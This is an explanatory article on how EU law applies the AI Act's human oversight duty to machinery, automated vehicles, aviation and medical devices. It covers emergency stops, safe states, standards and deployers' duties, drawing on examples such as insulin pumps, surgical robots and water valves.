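The official reason, given in Recital 42 of the Digital Omnibus, is that applying both the AI Act and machinery law to machinery "might lead to overlaps"; the recital also refers to the specific nature of the sector. According to EUROGIP, the practical benefit is that a manufacturer should not have to assess an AI safety component under the AI Act and then assess the whole machine again under machinery law. MedTech Europe made a similar case for medical devices in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, arguing that the risk to a patient from a glucose monitor's AI cannot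 be separated from the risk of the device.

The Omnibus gives some support to EDRi's objection that the move helps industrial AI avoid the high-risk rules. According to Recital 37, the AI Act addresses risks specific to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency, and complements product law "without duplicating" it. That is hard to reconcile with Recital 42. The Act already let makers combine the two sets of risk assessments and quality systems. There is a good case for a single procedure, but the legislators could have simplified the procedure while still applying Article 14 to machinery.

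### The delegated acts due by August 2028

The Omnibus requires the Commission to restore the missing protection through delegated acts, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These will add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the machinery regulation, which lists what manufacturers must build in. The new requirements must ensure that the relevant parts of Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act "are reflected", along with its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must also give a level of protection consistent with the Act.

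*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an online explainer, concludes that the protection "is not dropped, it is relocated". This describes the plan fairly, but the word "reflected" leaves the Commission considerable freedom. It could copy Article 14 nearly word for word or decide that an emergency stop and a warning light already reflect most of it. EUROGIP more cautiously says the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

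There is also no fallback if the Commission is late with the delegated acts. Article 14 will automatically bind makers of lifts with high-risk AI from 2 August 2028, because lifts are in Section A, but makers of high-risk industrial robots will have only the ordinary machinery rules until the delegated acts apply. The Commission has already missed a deadline for its classification guidelines, and Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within two months, or four if either asks for more time.

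The list of articles that the new rules are to reflect omits Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people. The new rules could therefore require a robot maker to build a good supervision screen without requiring the factory to put a trained person in front of it. General workplace safety law still applies to the factory, but it was not written with AI supervision in mind.

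### Machinery rules from January 2027

From 20 January 2027, makers must follow the machinery regulation, including the current Annex III. Makers that follow harmonised standards written for the AI Act are presumed to meet the machinery regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. This presumption helps very little for now, because most of those standards do not exist and the Commission has not yet added the requirements to the regulation.

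Annex III nevertheless contains a good deal of oversight, and most of it applies to every machine, whether or not its AI is high-risk. This matters because the warehouse robot with a frozen navigation model will usually fall outside the high-risk class. In the machinery regulation, the European Union requires a control that brings the machine safely to a complete stop and has priority over the start controls. Most machines also need an emergency stop:

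- People must be able to see, recognise and reach it quickly.
- It must stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks.
- It must work at all times, in every operating mode.
- Releasing it must not restart the machine, only make a restart possible.

When machines work together, the stop controls must also be able to stop connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. For example, if a robot arm loads a conveyor and only the arm stops, the moving conveyor may drop boxes on the person who pressed the button. The regulation exempts hand-held machines and machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

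The emergency stop must be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". The maker must first remove hazards through design, then add guards or sensors, and finally warn users about any remaining risks. A maker who relied on a worker to press the emergency stop instead of taking these steps would therefore break the regulation, even if the stop worked.

Further rules cover control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Such systems must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety decisions, which must remain available for a year. For a robot that learns new routes, the limit on movement could matter more than human supervision,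 because it applies even when nobody is watching.

The ergonomic rules require makers to reduce stress and fatigue by, among other things, avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also communicate clearly to operators what it will do and why. For example, a robot cart might project its next turn onto the floor, with a symbol showing that it is giving way to someone.

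The dispute about frozen models also affects these rules. If "self-evolving" covers only machines that keep learning after sale, a robot with a frozen neural network is exempt from the limit on movement, the recording duty and the duty to explain its planned actions. Its maker would still have to prevent errors in the control logic from causing hazardous situations, but could choose how. The Commission could use the delegated acts to close this gap only for high-risk systems, and many frozen systems are not high-risk.

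### Supervising a machine from a distance

The old machinery directive was written for machines whose movement is the responsibility of a driver or operator, so it does not suit a dumper that crosses a quarry alone. The new regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which it performs its essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. It also creates the role of supervisor, a person who monitors such a machine remotely but not continuously.

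Where relevant, the machine must have a "supervisory function". This must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of how the machine is operating and moving, and raise an alert when a present or approaching danger requires a person to step in. The machine must not be able to operate unless this function is active.

However, the function may only let the supervisor stop or start the machine remotely, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor can take these actions only if they can see the area, directly or through cameras, and the machine's protective devices are working. A quarry supervisor who thinks the dumper has chosen a bad route can stop it but cannot use this function to steer it along a better one. The machine must also keep performing its own safety functions while it carries out a remote order.

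These limits make sense for physical machines because a supervisor watching a screen 20 kilometres away may not see the mechanic behind the rear wheel. Letting that supervisor override the dumper's braking would create a new danger. Article 14 is mainly meant to give people enough control over an AI system, but the machinery regulation also restricts how much control remote supervisors have.

The regulation sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise. A person supervising thirty dumpers could receive every alert the law requires and still have time to respond only to the first.

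### Fully automated vehicles

Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets technical rules for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles that serve a fixed area, lorries that run between two depots, and cars that park themselves in a suitable garage. The Commission adopted it in August 2022, nearly two years before the AI Act became law.

The regulation does not require a human supervisor. A maker may include an operator on board or a "remote intervention operator" in its safety concept. Under the regulation, that operator may, for example, ask the system to stop or confirm a manoeuvre it proposes, but may not take over the driving task, which the system performs throughout. If a delivery van blocks a shuttle's lane, a remote operator might approve a path around it, but the shuttle steers itself and can still brake for a cyclist.

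Safety depends instead on the "minimal risk manoeuvre", in which the vehicle reduces the danger by bringing itself to a stop. It works roughly as follows:

1. The system detects a serious fault, or finds that it is leaving the conditions it was designed for, such as when heavy snow begins.
2. It slows down and stops in the safest place it can reach, given the traffic and the road.
3. It stays there until its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone.

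Passengers must also have a way to request such a stop. The advantage over Article 14 is that nobody has to notice the problem, but the system must then detect it. If the system misclassifies a flooded underpass as a wet road, it will not begin the manoeuvre on its own, and there may be nobody whose job is to notice. Stopping can also be dangerous, for instance on a level crossing.

National law can fill part of this gap, because member states set the conditions for driverless vehicles on their roads. Since 2021, Germany has required a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres while it is operating. A shuttle with EU approval might therefore need a human supervisor in one country but not in another.

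Vehicles are in Section B, so Article 14 will not bind carmakers on 2 August 2028. ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport, misleadingly gives vehicle safety components as an example of products whose high-risk duties begin on that date. The Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it next writes rules on AI safety components under vehicle law, but the Act sets no deadline for this, so the Commission could leave the vehicle rules unchanged for years.

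### Aircraft and drones

Section B lists the civil aviation regulation, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, only as far as it concerns unmanned aircraft. For aviation more broadly, the Act works through detailed rules written by the Commission. The original Act already required the Commission to take Articles 8 to 15 into account in rules on AI safety components in fields such as airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. The Omnibus extended this duty to rules made under seven more articles of the aviation regulation, which concern aircrew, flight operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. Recital 44 describes the change as a technical correction.

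"Taken into account" is a weaker instruction than the one for machinery, where the Commission must ensure by a deadline that the relevant requirements are reflected. For aviation, the Commission could consider Article 14, decide that existing cockpit procedures work better, and write something different. However, pilots and air traffic controllers need licences, so aviation law already demands more of the people who oversee the system than a general rule about competence would.

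The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing rules for AI that explicitly depend on how people and machines divide work. It uses three levels. At the first level, AI assists a person, for example by highlighting a runway on a display. At the second level, a person and the AI work as a team, and the AI may carry out some actions itself. The third level covers advanced automation with little or no human supervision.

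In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI, meant to help aviation meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The proposal includes guidance on human factors but covers only machine-learning systems at the two lowest levels of autonomy. EASA planned a second proposal applying the framework to particular fields of aviation. Starting with the less autonomous systems is sensible, because it is easier to write a test for a tool that advises a pilot than for one that replaces the pilot. However, this leaves the least guidance for the most autonomous systems, where human oversight is hardest.

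EU drone law defines an autonomous operation as one during which the remote pilot is unable to intervene. EASA does not allow such flights in the "open" category, in which people can fly small drones without prior permission, so an operator needs an authorisation. A drone that follows a programmed route while its pilot can take over is not autonomous in this sense. Losing the ability to intervene can therefore move a drone flight into a stricter regime, but it never moves an AI system into one under Article 6 of the AI Act.

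### Medical devices

Of the four groups, only medical devices fall directly under Article 14. From 2 August 2028, it will bind makers of devices with high-risk AI, a category that includes most AI devices that a notified body must check. Medical device law imposes no general duty of human oversight, but it requires makers to reduce the risk of user error. Devices that deliver drugs must also be able to prevent or signal a dangerous dose.

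Taylor Wessing reports that MedTech Europe, the German association BVMed and other industry groups wanted a single route to compliance through device law. According to Medical Device Network, Parliament voted by a large majority on 26 March 2026 to move the device regulations to Section B. An expert quoted there welcomed the idea but expected a "disorderly transition" before companies saw any benefit. The Council's position prevailed in May, so the regulations stayed in Section A.

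The industry received a smaller concession in Article 2(13), which lets the Commission adopt delegated acts limiting duties that a Section A law already covers equally well. These acts can limit duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, but they may not reduce the overall level of protection. The deadline for these acts is a year before Article 14 starts to apply to devices.

This power covers Article 14, but the Commission would have difficulty justifying a complete exemption. Suppose an insulin pump sounds an alarm when it detects a dangerous dose. The alarm serves part of Article 14's purpose by warning the patient. But it won't sound if the software wrongly considers a dose safe, and it doesn't show that the patient can understand the pump's limits or stop it. The Commission could more easily excuse the maker from repeating a usability test that device law already requires. The power does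 not cover Article 26, so a hospital would keep its own oversight duties even if the maker's became lighter.

The revision of the medical device regulations is the larger threat to Article 14. The Commission proposed it on 16 December 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). The proposal would also move both regulations to Section B of Annex I, which would reopen the question that the Omnibus settled in May. MedTech Europe called the revision "the critical vehicle" for addressing the concerns that remained after the Omnibus deal.

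Parliament's public health committee has since approved a version of the proposal that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. In the Council, health ministers agreed on a compromise by the Irish Presidency on 8 December, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026). Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a joint text, so the proposal is not yet law.

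In *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, welcomes some of the ministers' changes but warns that fewer independent checks and lower safety requirements for AI would create safety gaps. The association has a financial interest in keeping such checks, which its members are paid to do, but its warning still suggests that the ministers' text would loosen the AI rules in some way. If devices move to Section B, patients' protection will depend on whether the final law requires the Commission to carry Article 14 over, as it must for machinery.

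### Where protection is weaker, equal or stronger

The table compares the rules for each group with Article 14, leaving aside the delegated acts that the Commission still has to write.

| Sector | Weaker than Article 14 | About equal | Stronger than Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | No general duty to help a supervisor understand the AI's limits or disregard its output | People can stop the machine | The emergency stop applies to most machines, high-risk or not, and autonomous mobile machines cannot run while a required supervisory function is off |
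| Fully automated vehicles | EU law does not require anyone to monitor the vehicle | Passengers can request a stop | The vehicle must stop itself when it detects a serious fault or leaves its intended conditions |
| Aviation | The Commission only has to take Article 14 into account, with no deadline | Remote pilots can normally intervene in drone flights | Licensed crews and controllers, and stricter treatment of drone flights in which nobody can intervene |
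| Medical devices | Nothing at present, though Article 2(13) or the device revision could change this | Article 14 itself applies from August 2028 | Device law adds its own requirements on user errors and dangerous doses |

The sector laws work best when a machine does something visibly dangerous and has to stop quickly. Article 14 adds most when the machine appears to be working normally and a person has to realise that it is wrong. Suppose a high-risk surgical robot and a high-risk factory robot use the same vision model, which is unreliable on wet, shiny surfaces. The surgical robot's maker will have to design it so that the surgeon can understand and watch for this weakness. The factory robot's maker must warn of any risk that remains after its other safeguards, but until the delegated acts apply, it has no general duty to help the worker recognise when the model is failing. Even with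 an excellent emergency stop, the worker may see no reason to press it until the arm is already moving the wrong way.

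## What must the maker build in so that people can oversee the system?

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, and to do so before sale. The deployer has separate duties once the system is running. The July 2026 amendment did not change Article 14's wording. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated official text, says people must be able to "interpret" an output or "disregard" it. This wording suits software that shows someone a result better than it suits a machine, because a person cannot disregard a robotic instrument that is already cutting.

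### What "effectively overseen" requires

Under Article 14(1), providers must design their systems, including the screens and controls, so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". The Act does not define "effectively", and the period of use could mean either the moments when a system is acting or its whole service life. An engineer at a water company who reviews the past week's valve movements every Monday oversees the controller during its service life, but not while it turns a valve. Her review could catch a sensor that drifts over several months. If a surgical robot makes a bad cut, however, a later review can only protect future patients. A provider whose machine can injure someone in a single movement should therefore design it so that people can oversee it while it moves.

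Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. This applies particularly to risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. If a maker knows that its infusion pump might calculate ten times the right dose, it should cap the dose in the software before relying on a nurse to notice. Article 14(2) does not mention risks to property, although the Act's definition of a safety component does. The maker of a controller that could only damage property, for example by flooding an empty cellar, therefore arguably has less to do under Article 14.

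Oversight measures must also be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Adding supervisors for a more autonomous machine does not help if it acts faster than they can react. AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, takes a more workable approach in a non-binding guide to Article 14. It advises that the less a person can oversee a system, the more demanding the checks and governance around it have to be.

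When nobody can effectively oversee a machine, its provider can probably still comply with Article 14 by testing it more, though this reading leaves open how much testing makes up for a missing supervisor. A stricter reader could object that Article 14(1) contains no exception, so the provider of such a machine has not complied, however much it tests. The words "when technically feasible" in Article 14(3) soften only the duty to build measures into the product. But Article 14(4) requires the specific abilities it lists only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the strict reading could ban a fully automatic defibrillator, which has to decide within seconds whether to give a shock. Europe's standards bodies also seem to expect such systems to remain lawful, because their draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has a clause headed "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention",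 according to the contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN.

### Measures in the product and measures left to the deployer

Article 14(3) lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The provider must identify the deployer's measures before sale. In an infusion pump, for example, the dose limit, the stop button and an independent flow sensor belong in the product. Only the hospital can decide how many pumps one nurse watches or keep a spare on the ward, so the provider has to tell the hospital what is needed.

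In practice, the provider of a machine could rarely leave all oversight measures to the deployer, even though the words "either one or both" seem to allow it. Article 14(4) requires the provider to deliver the system in a form that lets people stop it, and a hospital cannot add a stop function to a sealed pump. Unplugging the pump may not stop it if it has a battery. The draft standard also has clauses on the conditions for deployer measures and on "Limitations on residual risk", apparently to limit how much risk a provider can pass on to its customers.

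Some machines have no deployer. A family that heats its home with a gas boiler, for example, has no oversight duties under the Act. If the boiler's AI is high-risk, Article 14(1) still binds the maker, but there is no deployer to carry out any of the oversight measures. The maker should therefore build them all in, with controls that an untrained person can use. A pump that a patient wears at home can raise the same problem, unless a clinic supplies and monitors it and so counts as the deployer.

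### The five abilities when the output is a movement or a dose

The people assigned to oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits and notice when something is wrong. They can study a recommendation before acting on it, but a physical movement may be over before they can assess it. A surgeon overseeing a robot therefore needs to see what the arm is about to do. The screen could show the planned path and mark areas where reflections prevent the software from judging depth.

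The overseer also needs information that does not pass through the system. If a pressure sensor in a water main sticks at four bar, the controller acts on that reading and the operator's screen shows it too, so the operator has no reason to worry. A second sensor on a separate circuit would reveal the fault.

People must be able to remain aware of **automation bias**, their tendency to rely too much on the system. Article 14(4)(b) stresses systems that inform or recommend, where the bias leads someone to accept a bad suggestion. When a machine acts by itself, the same bias leads to inattention, as when the operator stops looking at the valve display after three hundred uneventful hours. A warning in the manual might satisfy the wording, which requires only awareness, but it would do little for that operator. AESIA suggests a more useful measure, a test mode in which the system makes deliberate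 errors to check whether staff catch them. It would limit this mode to test environments, since a deliberate error could cause a real error if the system were in use.

**Interpreting the output.** A dose of two units of insulin may be right after a meal but dangerous if the patient took four units an hour ago. A pump should therefore show, next to the proposed dose, how much earlier insulin is still active. Movements need interpretation too. A surgical arm may slow down because it is approaching delicate tissue or because it is losing its camera signal, and the surgeon should respond differently in each case. AESIA recommends explanations that suit the reader and show what would have changed the output. For example, a pump could report that it would have given no insulin if the glucose reading had been slightly lower.

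People can't disregard an autonomous machine's action by doing nothing, as they can with a recommendation, so the maker has to give them a way to refuse the action and enough time to use it. If an operator overrides the controller by setting a valve by hand, the controller must hold that setting until she releases it. Otherwise, it may move the valve back ten seconds later.

A machine's physical actions often cannot be reversed. An operator can reopen a valve but cannot remove insulin from a patient, who would need sugar to counter it. Article 14(4)(d) lists disregarding, overriding and reversing as alternatives, so a machine whose actions cannot be reversed can still comply. Its maker then has to put more effort into giving people a chance to refuse an action before the machine takes it.

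**Intervening and stopping.** People must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure.

Article 14(5) also requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but this requirement does not apply to other uses of AI, such as controlling robots, pumps or valves.

### What a halt in a safe state involves

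The stop must bring the system to "a halt in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state, but a reasonable definition is that the halted system presents no unacceptable hazard. Whether the halt is safe depends largely on what the button stops. A button that halts only the AI software may leave a drug pump running at the last rate the software set. Cutting the power stops the pump, but may also turn off its alarm and display.

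The standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, gives machine builders a vocabulary for this problem by distinguishing three categories of stop. Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, explains that a machine's risk assessment and functions determine which of them it needs. A surgical arm poses the same physical problem as a factory arm, although the standard was not written for Article 14.

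| Stop category | What happens | Power afterwards | Suitable in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine loses power immediately and stops without control | Off | Yes |
| 1 | The machine brakes under control and then loses power | Off | Yes |
| 2 | The machine brakes under control | On | No |

The last column follows wenglor's *Stop Category*, from a sensor manufacturer, which reserves category 2 for changes of operating mode.

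A category 0 stop depends least on the control system. However, Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that it brakes each joint of a robot arm as fast as possible, so the arm can leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path until it stands still. The company uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety-related part of the control system has a fault.

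Suppose a surgeon presses stop while a robotic instrument is beside an artery. With a category 0 stop, the instrument might swerve a few millimetres and cause the injury she wanted to prevent. With a category 1 stop, it follows its planned path for a moment longer, and that path may be wrong. A category 1 stop also needs a working controller. If AI planned the movement, the maker should have a separate, simpler controller do the braking, because otherwise the surgeon is relying on the faulty software to stop the instrument.

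A machine can be dangerous even without power, since a vacuum gripper may drop what it is holding and a centrifuge keeps spinning. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people not to enter a machine's zone of operation while it coasts down. The right stop category can differ between two installations of the same robot, and the robot maker ABB's *Safety manual for robot* allows either category 0 or category 1 for the emergency stop.

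Other machines need power to keep a process safe, so cutting it creates a hazard. A gas appliance should shut off its fuel immediately, but its fan may need to keep running to clear the fumes. A lift that stops between floors traps its passengers, which could be fatal in a fire, so its safe state is normally at a floor with the doors open.

Closing a water valve too fast can be dangerous, because the moving water behind it has to stop and its momentum raises the pressure. For a sudden closure, the rise is Δp = ρ × c × Δv, where ρ is the water's density, c is the speed of a pressure wave in the pipe and Δv is the change in flow speed. Water's density is about 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, and the wave travels at roughly 1,000 metres per second in a metal pipe. Stopping a flow of one metre per second therefore raises the pressure by about a million pascals, or ten bar, in mains that often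 run at only a few bar. In a pipe one kilometre long, the wave takes two seconds to travel to the far end and back, and any closure faster than that produces the full surge.

A stop button that suddenly shut every valve could burst the water main. It may be safer to leave the valves where they are and hand control to an operator. That might be safe for an hour at night but not through the morning peak in demand. The maker therefore has to work out both how to halt the system and how long it will stay safe once halted.

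Restarting can be dangerous too. According to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*, a category 0 stop under the American standard NFPA 79 requires a reset to the initial state. If a drug pump lost its record of the last dose in such a reset, it could repeat that dose.

### Approving, supervising and commanding

Article 14 does not set how often a person must be involved. AESIA distinguishes three forms of oversight, and a maker can combine them.

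In "human in the loop" oversight, a person approves each action before the machine carries it out. AESIA usually recommends this for high-risk systems, but accepts that there are often too many actions for this to be possible. If an automated insulin pump recalculated the dose every five minutes, each patient would need 288 approvals a day. At ten seconds per approval, a doctor with fifty patients would need forty hours a day to approve every dose. Approval suits occasional actions with serious consequences, such as the start of a cut, much better than continuous control.

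In "human on the loop" oversight, the machine acts without waiting for approval. AESIA describes this as checking afterwards, with some way to reverse the action, and does not particularly recommend it for high-risk systems because the harm may be hard to undo. That warning is fair for review after the event, but AESIA's description leaves out the form most relevant to machines, in which someone watches the action and can interrupt it. For example, an operator who sees pressure climb over ten minutes can step in before anything bursts. The contents list of DIN's draft separates continuous monitoring and alert-triggered intervention from retrospective review, which is a more useful division for physical systems.

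"Human in command" means that a person decides whether, when and how to use the system. AESIA says this form of oversight must always be present. A surgeon might allow automatic suturing on a straight wound and forbid it near a large blood vessel. She can take her time because she decides before the machine starts. Human command can therefore work even for a machine that is too fast to supervise. Its weakness is that conditions can change after the decision. To support this form of oversight, the maker has to state precisely where the system works and let the deployer lock the modes it does not want.

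### The insulin pump in the Spanish guide

AESIA's guide, which it last revised on 10 December 2025, came out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, a pilot in which companies and authorities worked on compliance together. One of its two running examples is a smart insulin pump. The pump is imaginary, and AESIA warns readers not to treat the example as a specification. Oversight of a dose works roughly as follows:

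1. The system collects the patient's blood values.
2. It proposes the next dose.
3. A doctor validates or adjusts the dose.
4. The patient loads that amount into the pump and administers it.
5. The system records both its own proposal and the final decision.

The doctor sees medical information that shows whether the doses are having the right effect. Technicians see the same information from a technical angle, and patients get an explanation like the one a doctor would give at a check-up. AESIA explicitly gives only the doctor the power to change a dose. The patient can raise an alert and could in practice decline to take the insulin, but AESIA does not discuss whether a patient may overrule the doctor and the machine.

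The example is of limited use to makers of autonomous devices because this pump never doses on its own, which makes it closer to a prescription service than to a closed-loop pump.

The doctor's check can also miss a faulty sensor, because the doctor in AESIA's example compares the proposed dose with blood values that the same system collected. Yet AESIA justifies the check with a scenario in which a faulty device misreads the patient's blood and the system proposes the wrong dose. If the sensor reports 15 millimoles of glucose per litre when the true value is 5, a large dose looks correct and even a careful doctor will approve it. A finger-prick test with a separate meter would reveal the error. AESIA's example of a deliberate test error does not cover this case, since it uses abnormal blood values that the doctor is supposed to spot.

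The guide gives the least detail on stopping the system. AESIA requires a way to deactivate it immediately at every level of autonomy, and a business continuity plan to restore the functions it supported. The guide does not explain what happens to the patient in the meantime. Stopping an insulin pump can be safe or dangerous, depending on the patient's blood sugar. Pumps usually deliver only fast-acting insulin, and people with type 1 diabetes make almost none of their own. If delivery stops, their blood sugar can rise within hours and lead to ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids that can be fatal. But if their blood sugar is already too low, stopping is the right response because more insulin could kill them.

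A better design would give the user two commands. One would suspend insulin when blood sugar is low and sound an alarm if the suspension lasted too long. The other would end automatic dosing and return the pump to a fixed background rate set by a doctor. Neither command is safe at every blood sugar level, so the pump should show the current level next to the controls. The patient should also carry an insulin pen in case the pump fails completely.

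AESIA also lets the deployer choose the level of autonomy and expects the provider to supply the mechanisms for each level. This fits poorly with Article 14(3), which has the provider identify the oversight measures. Suppose a maker has tested its pump only with a doctor approving each dose. A clinic that switched approval off would be using the pump in a mode that nobody had checked for safety. The maker should offer only the levels it has tested and lock the others.

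### Risk management, instructions and logs

A maker needs the risk management that Article 9 requires to choose sensible oversight measures. As in machinery law, safer design comes first, then controls, and only then information and training for deployers. For the faulty glucose sensor, the maker could fit a second sensor. It could also add an alarm for implausible jumps and tell patients when to do a finger-prick test, but these two measures depend on somebody paying attention.

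The advice about finger-prick tests belongs in the instructions under Article 13, which must describe the system's limits and its oversight measures. AESIA notes that the duty in Article 14(4)(a) to let overseers understand the system overlaps with Article 13(3)(b). For a machine, useful instructions would also cover how long it takes to stop, which parts keep moving and how long it stays safe once stopped.

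Article 12 requires automatic logs. AESIA recommends recording the system's action and the person's final decision. These records would show how often people override the system, but not whether they had time to do so. A machine's log should also record when the alert sounded, when the person pressed stop and when the movement ended. If the alert came half a second before an injury, retraining the operator would not help, and the maker would need to change the design.

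### The state of the standards and guidance

Makers who are waiting for a standard on oversight may be looking for the wrong document. Draft prEN 18229-1 originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight together, as ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229:2025*, from the Serbian standards body, describes it. AESIA's guide still refers to that version. The drafters have since split it into three parts:

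- **Part 1, logging:** the public enquiry on the narrower draft began on 28 May 2026, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, from one of the two European bodies writing the standards.
- **Part 2, transparency:** StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists this as prEN 18229-2.
- **Part 3, human oversight:** DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

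According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the British standards body BSI, Part 3 is not specific to any sector and is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Its contents list includes clauses on reaction time, overload and the transition to a safe state, which are important for machines. But a standard for every sector is unlikely to specify the safe state of a lift or an insulin pump, so makers will still need product standards and their own analysis.

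The final version could come quickly. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure that lets an AI standard skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, leaving the comments for the next version. If they apply it to Part 3, the first edition could appear without corrections that commenters requested. The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the standards bodies' work more open.

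A finished standard protects makers only after the European Commission has reviewed it and referenced it in the Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. After that, an authority has to prove that a maker who followed the standard did not comply. The standards that oversight relies on are not ready either. The risk management standard was still a draft in May, according to CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) described two logging standards that were not yet final.

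The Commission also planned to issue guidance during 2026 on how to meet the high-risk requirements, according to Interoperable Europe, an EU website. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that the draft guidelines of May cover only classification and that guidance on compliance is to follow. The Commission had apparently published none on Article 14 by early December 2026. For now, a company designing a pump or a valve controller has to decide for itself what a safe state is, and it should keep a record of its tests and reasoning in case an authority asks for them.

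## What must the organisation that uses the system do?

However well the maker designs the stop function, the deployer chooses who is on duty to use it, and Article 26 of the AI Act governs that choice. The July 2026 amendment did not change the article, which will apply from the same dates as the provider's duties, December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for products. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, by a practitioner who helps deployers prepare, describes a common misconception among them that compliance is "the vendor's job".

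The European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces the full text. For a machine, the main duties come in roughly this order:

1. Before the system starts at a workplace, the employer informs the workers' representatives and the affected workers.
2. The deployer assigns oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
3. It uses the system in accordance with the provider's instructions.
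4. It makes sure that any input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative.
5. It monitors the system as the instructions describe and informs the provider where relevant.
6. If it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it suspends use. It also informs the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on the market.
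7. It reports serious incidents immediately, first to the provider, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.
8. It keeps the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

The deployer may organise its own staff and resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. For example, if a robot's instructions require someone who can reach the machine within two minutes, a factory can choose whom to send and where that person sits, but it can't extend the limit to ten minutes.

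The deployer must suspend use once it has "reason to consider" that there may be a risk, so it can't wait for an injury or for the provider to confirm a fault. Article 79(1) takes the meaning of "risk" from general product law, where it is narrower than in ordinary speech and covers only dangers beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. A forklift that has twice failed to detect a person in a dark jacket very probably meets that test, but a theoretical chance of hitting someone is not enough. The duty to suspend covers risks that arise when the deployer follows the instructions. A factory that creates the danger by running the forklift faster than the instructions allow is already in breach and has to slow it down.

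Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An incident counts even if the system causes it only indirectly, for example when a stalled robot delays a resuscitation team and the patient dies. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it must follow the reporting rules that Article 73 sets for providers. These allow at most 15 days to report most incidents and 10 days to report a death.

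Article 26 entitles workers to information but not to a say in the decision, though national law and collective agreements can give them more. Deployers of robots and valve controllers do not have to carry out the Act's separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights, because Article 27 covers only Annex III uses and, among those, excludes critical infrastructure.

### Authority to stop an expensive machine

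The Act does not define competence, authority or support. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council required the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, but set no deadline.

Authority is the hardest of these to provide, because stopping a machine costs money. Suppose an overseer at a bottling plant sees an AI-controlled arm twitch towards a walkway. Stopping the line for an hour costs €20,000. She thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that the arm will injure someone, and the company values such an injury at €2 million. The expected harm is €40,000, so she should stop the line. But 49 times out of 50, nobody would have been hurt anyway, and her manager will see only the lost production.

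McClune (2026) argues in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you* that the Act requires a person who can override the system, but that "the systems penalize exactly that person". On a production line, the penalty can be a lost bonus.

To have useful authority, the overseer must be able to stop the line without asking anyone, because the arm keeps moving while she phones the production manager. She must not be penalised for a reasonable mistake, and the manager must not be able to restart the line over her objection before someone competent has examined the arm. McClune also describes companies that dismissed senior staff and now hire them as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. These contractors may know the process better than anyone, but if the production manager decides whether to renew their contracts, they need written protection so that they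 can stop the system without risking renewal.

An employer doesn't have to give anyone an unlimited right to halt production. It can set criteria for stopping, ask for a written reason afterwards, and retrain someone who keeps halting the line because of reflections on the floor. A rule that limits stops to five minutes would be much harder to defend, since the fault may take an hour to find.

IAPP expects organisations to be judged in practice on whether they can show how they use and monitor each system, keep logs and escalate problems. To check whether staff have the authority to intervene, an inspector could ask what happened to the last person who stopped the line. If a plant has hundreds of alarms a year and nobody has ever stopped the line, the inspector should ask why.

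### Training overseers under the softer Article 4

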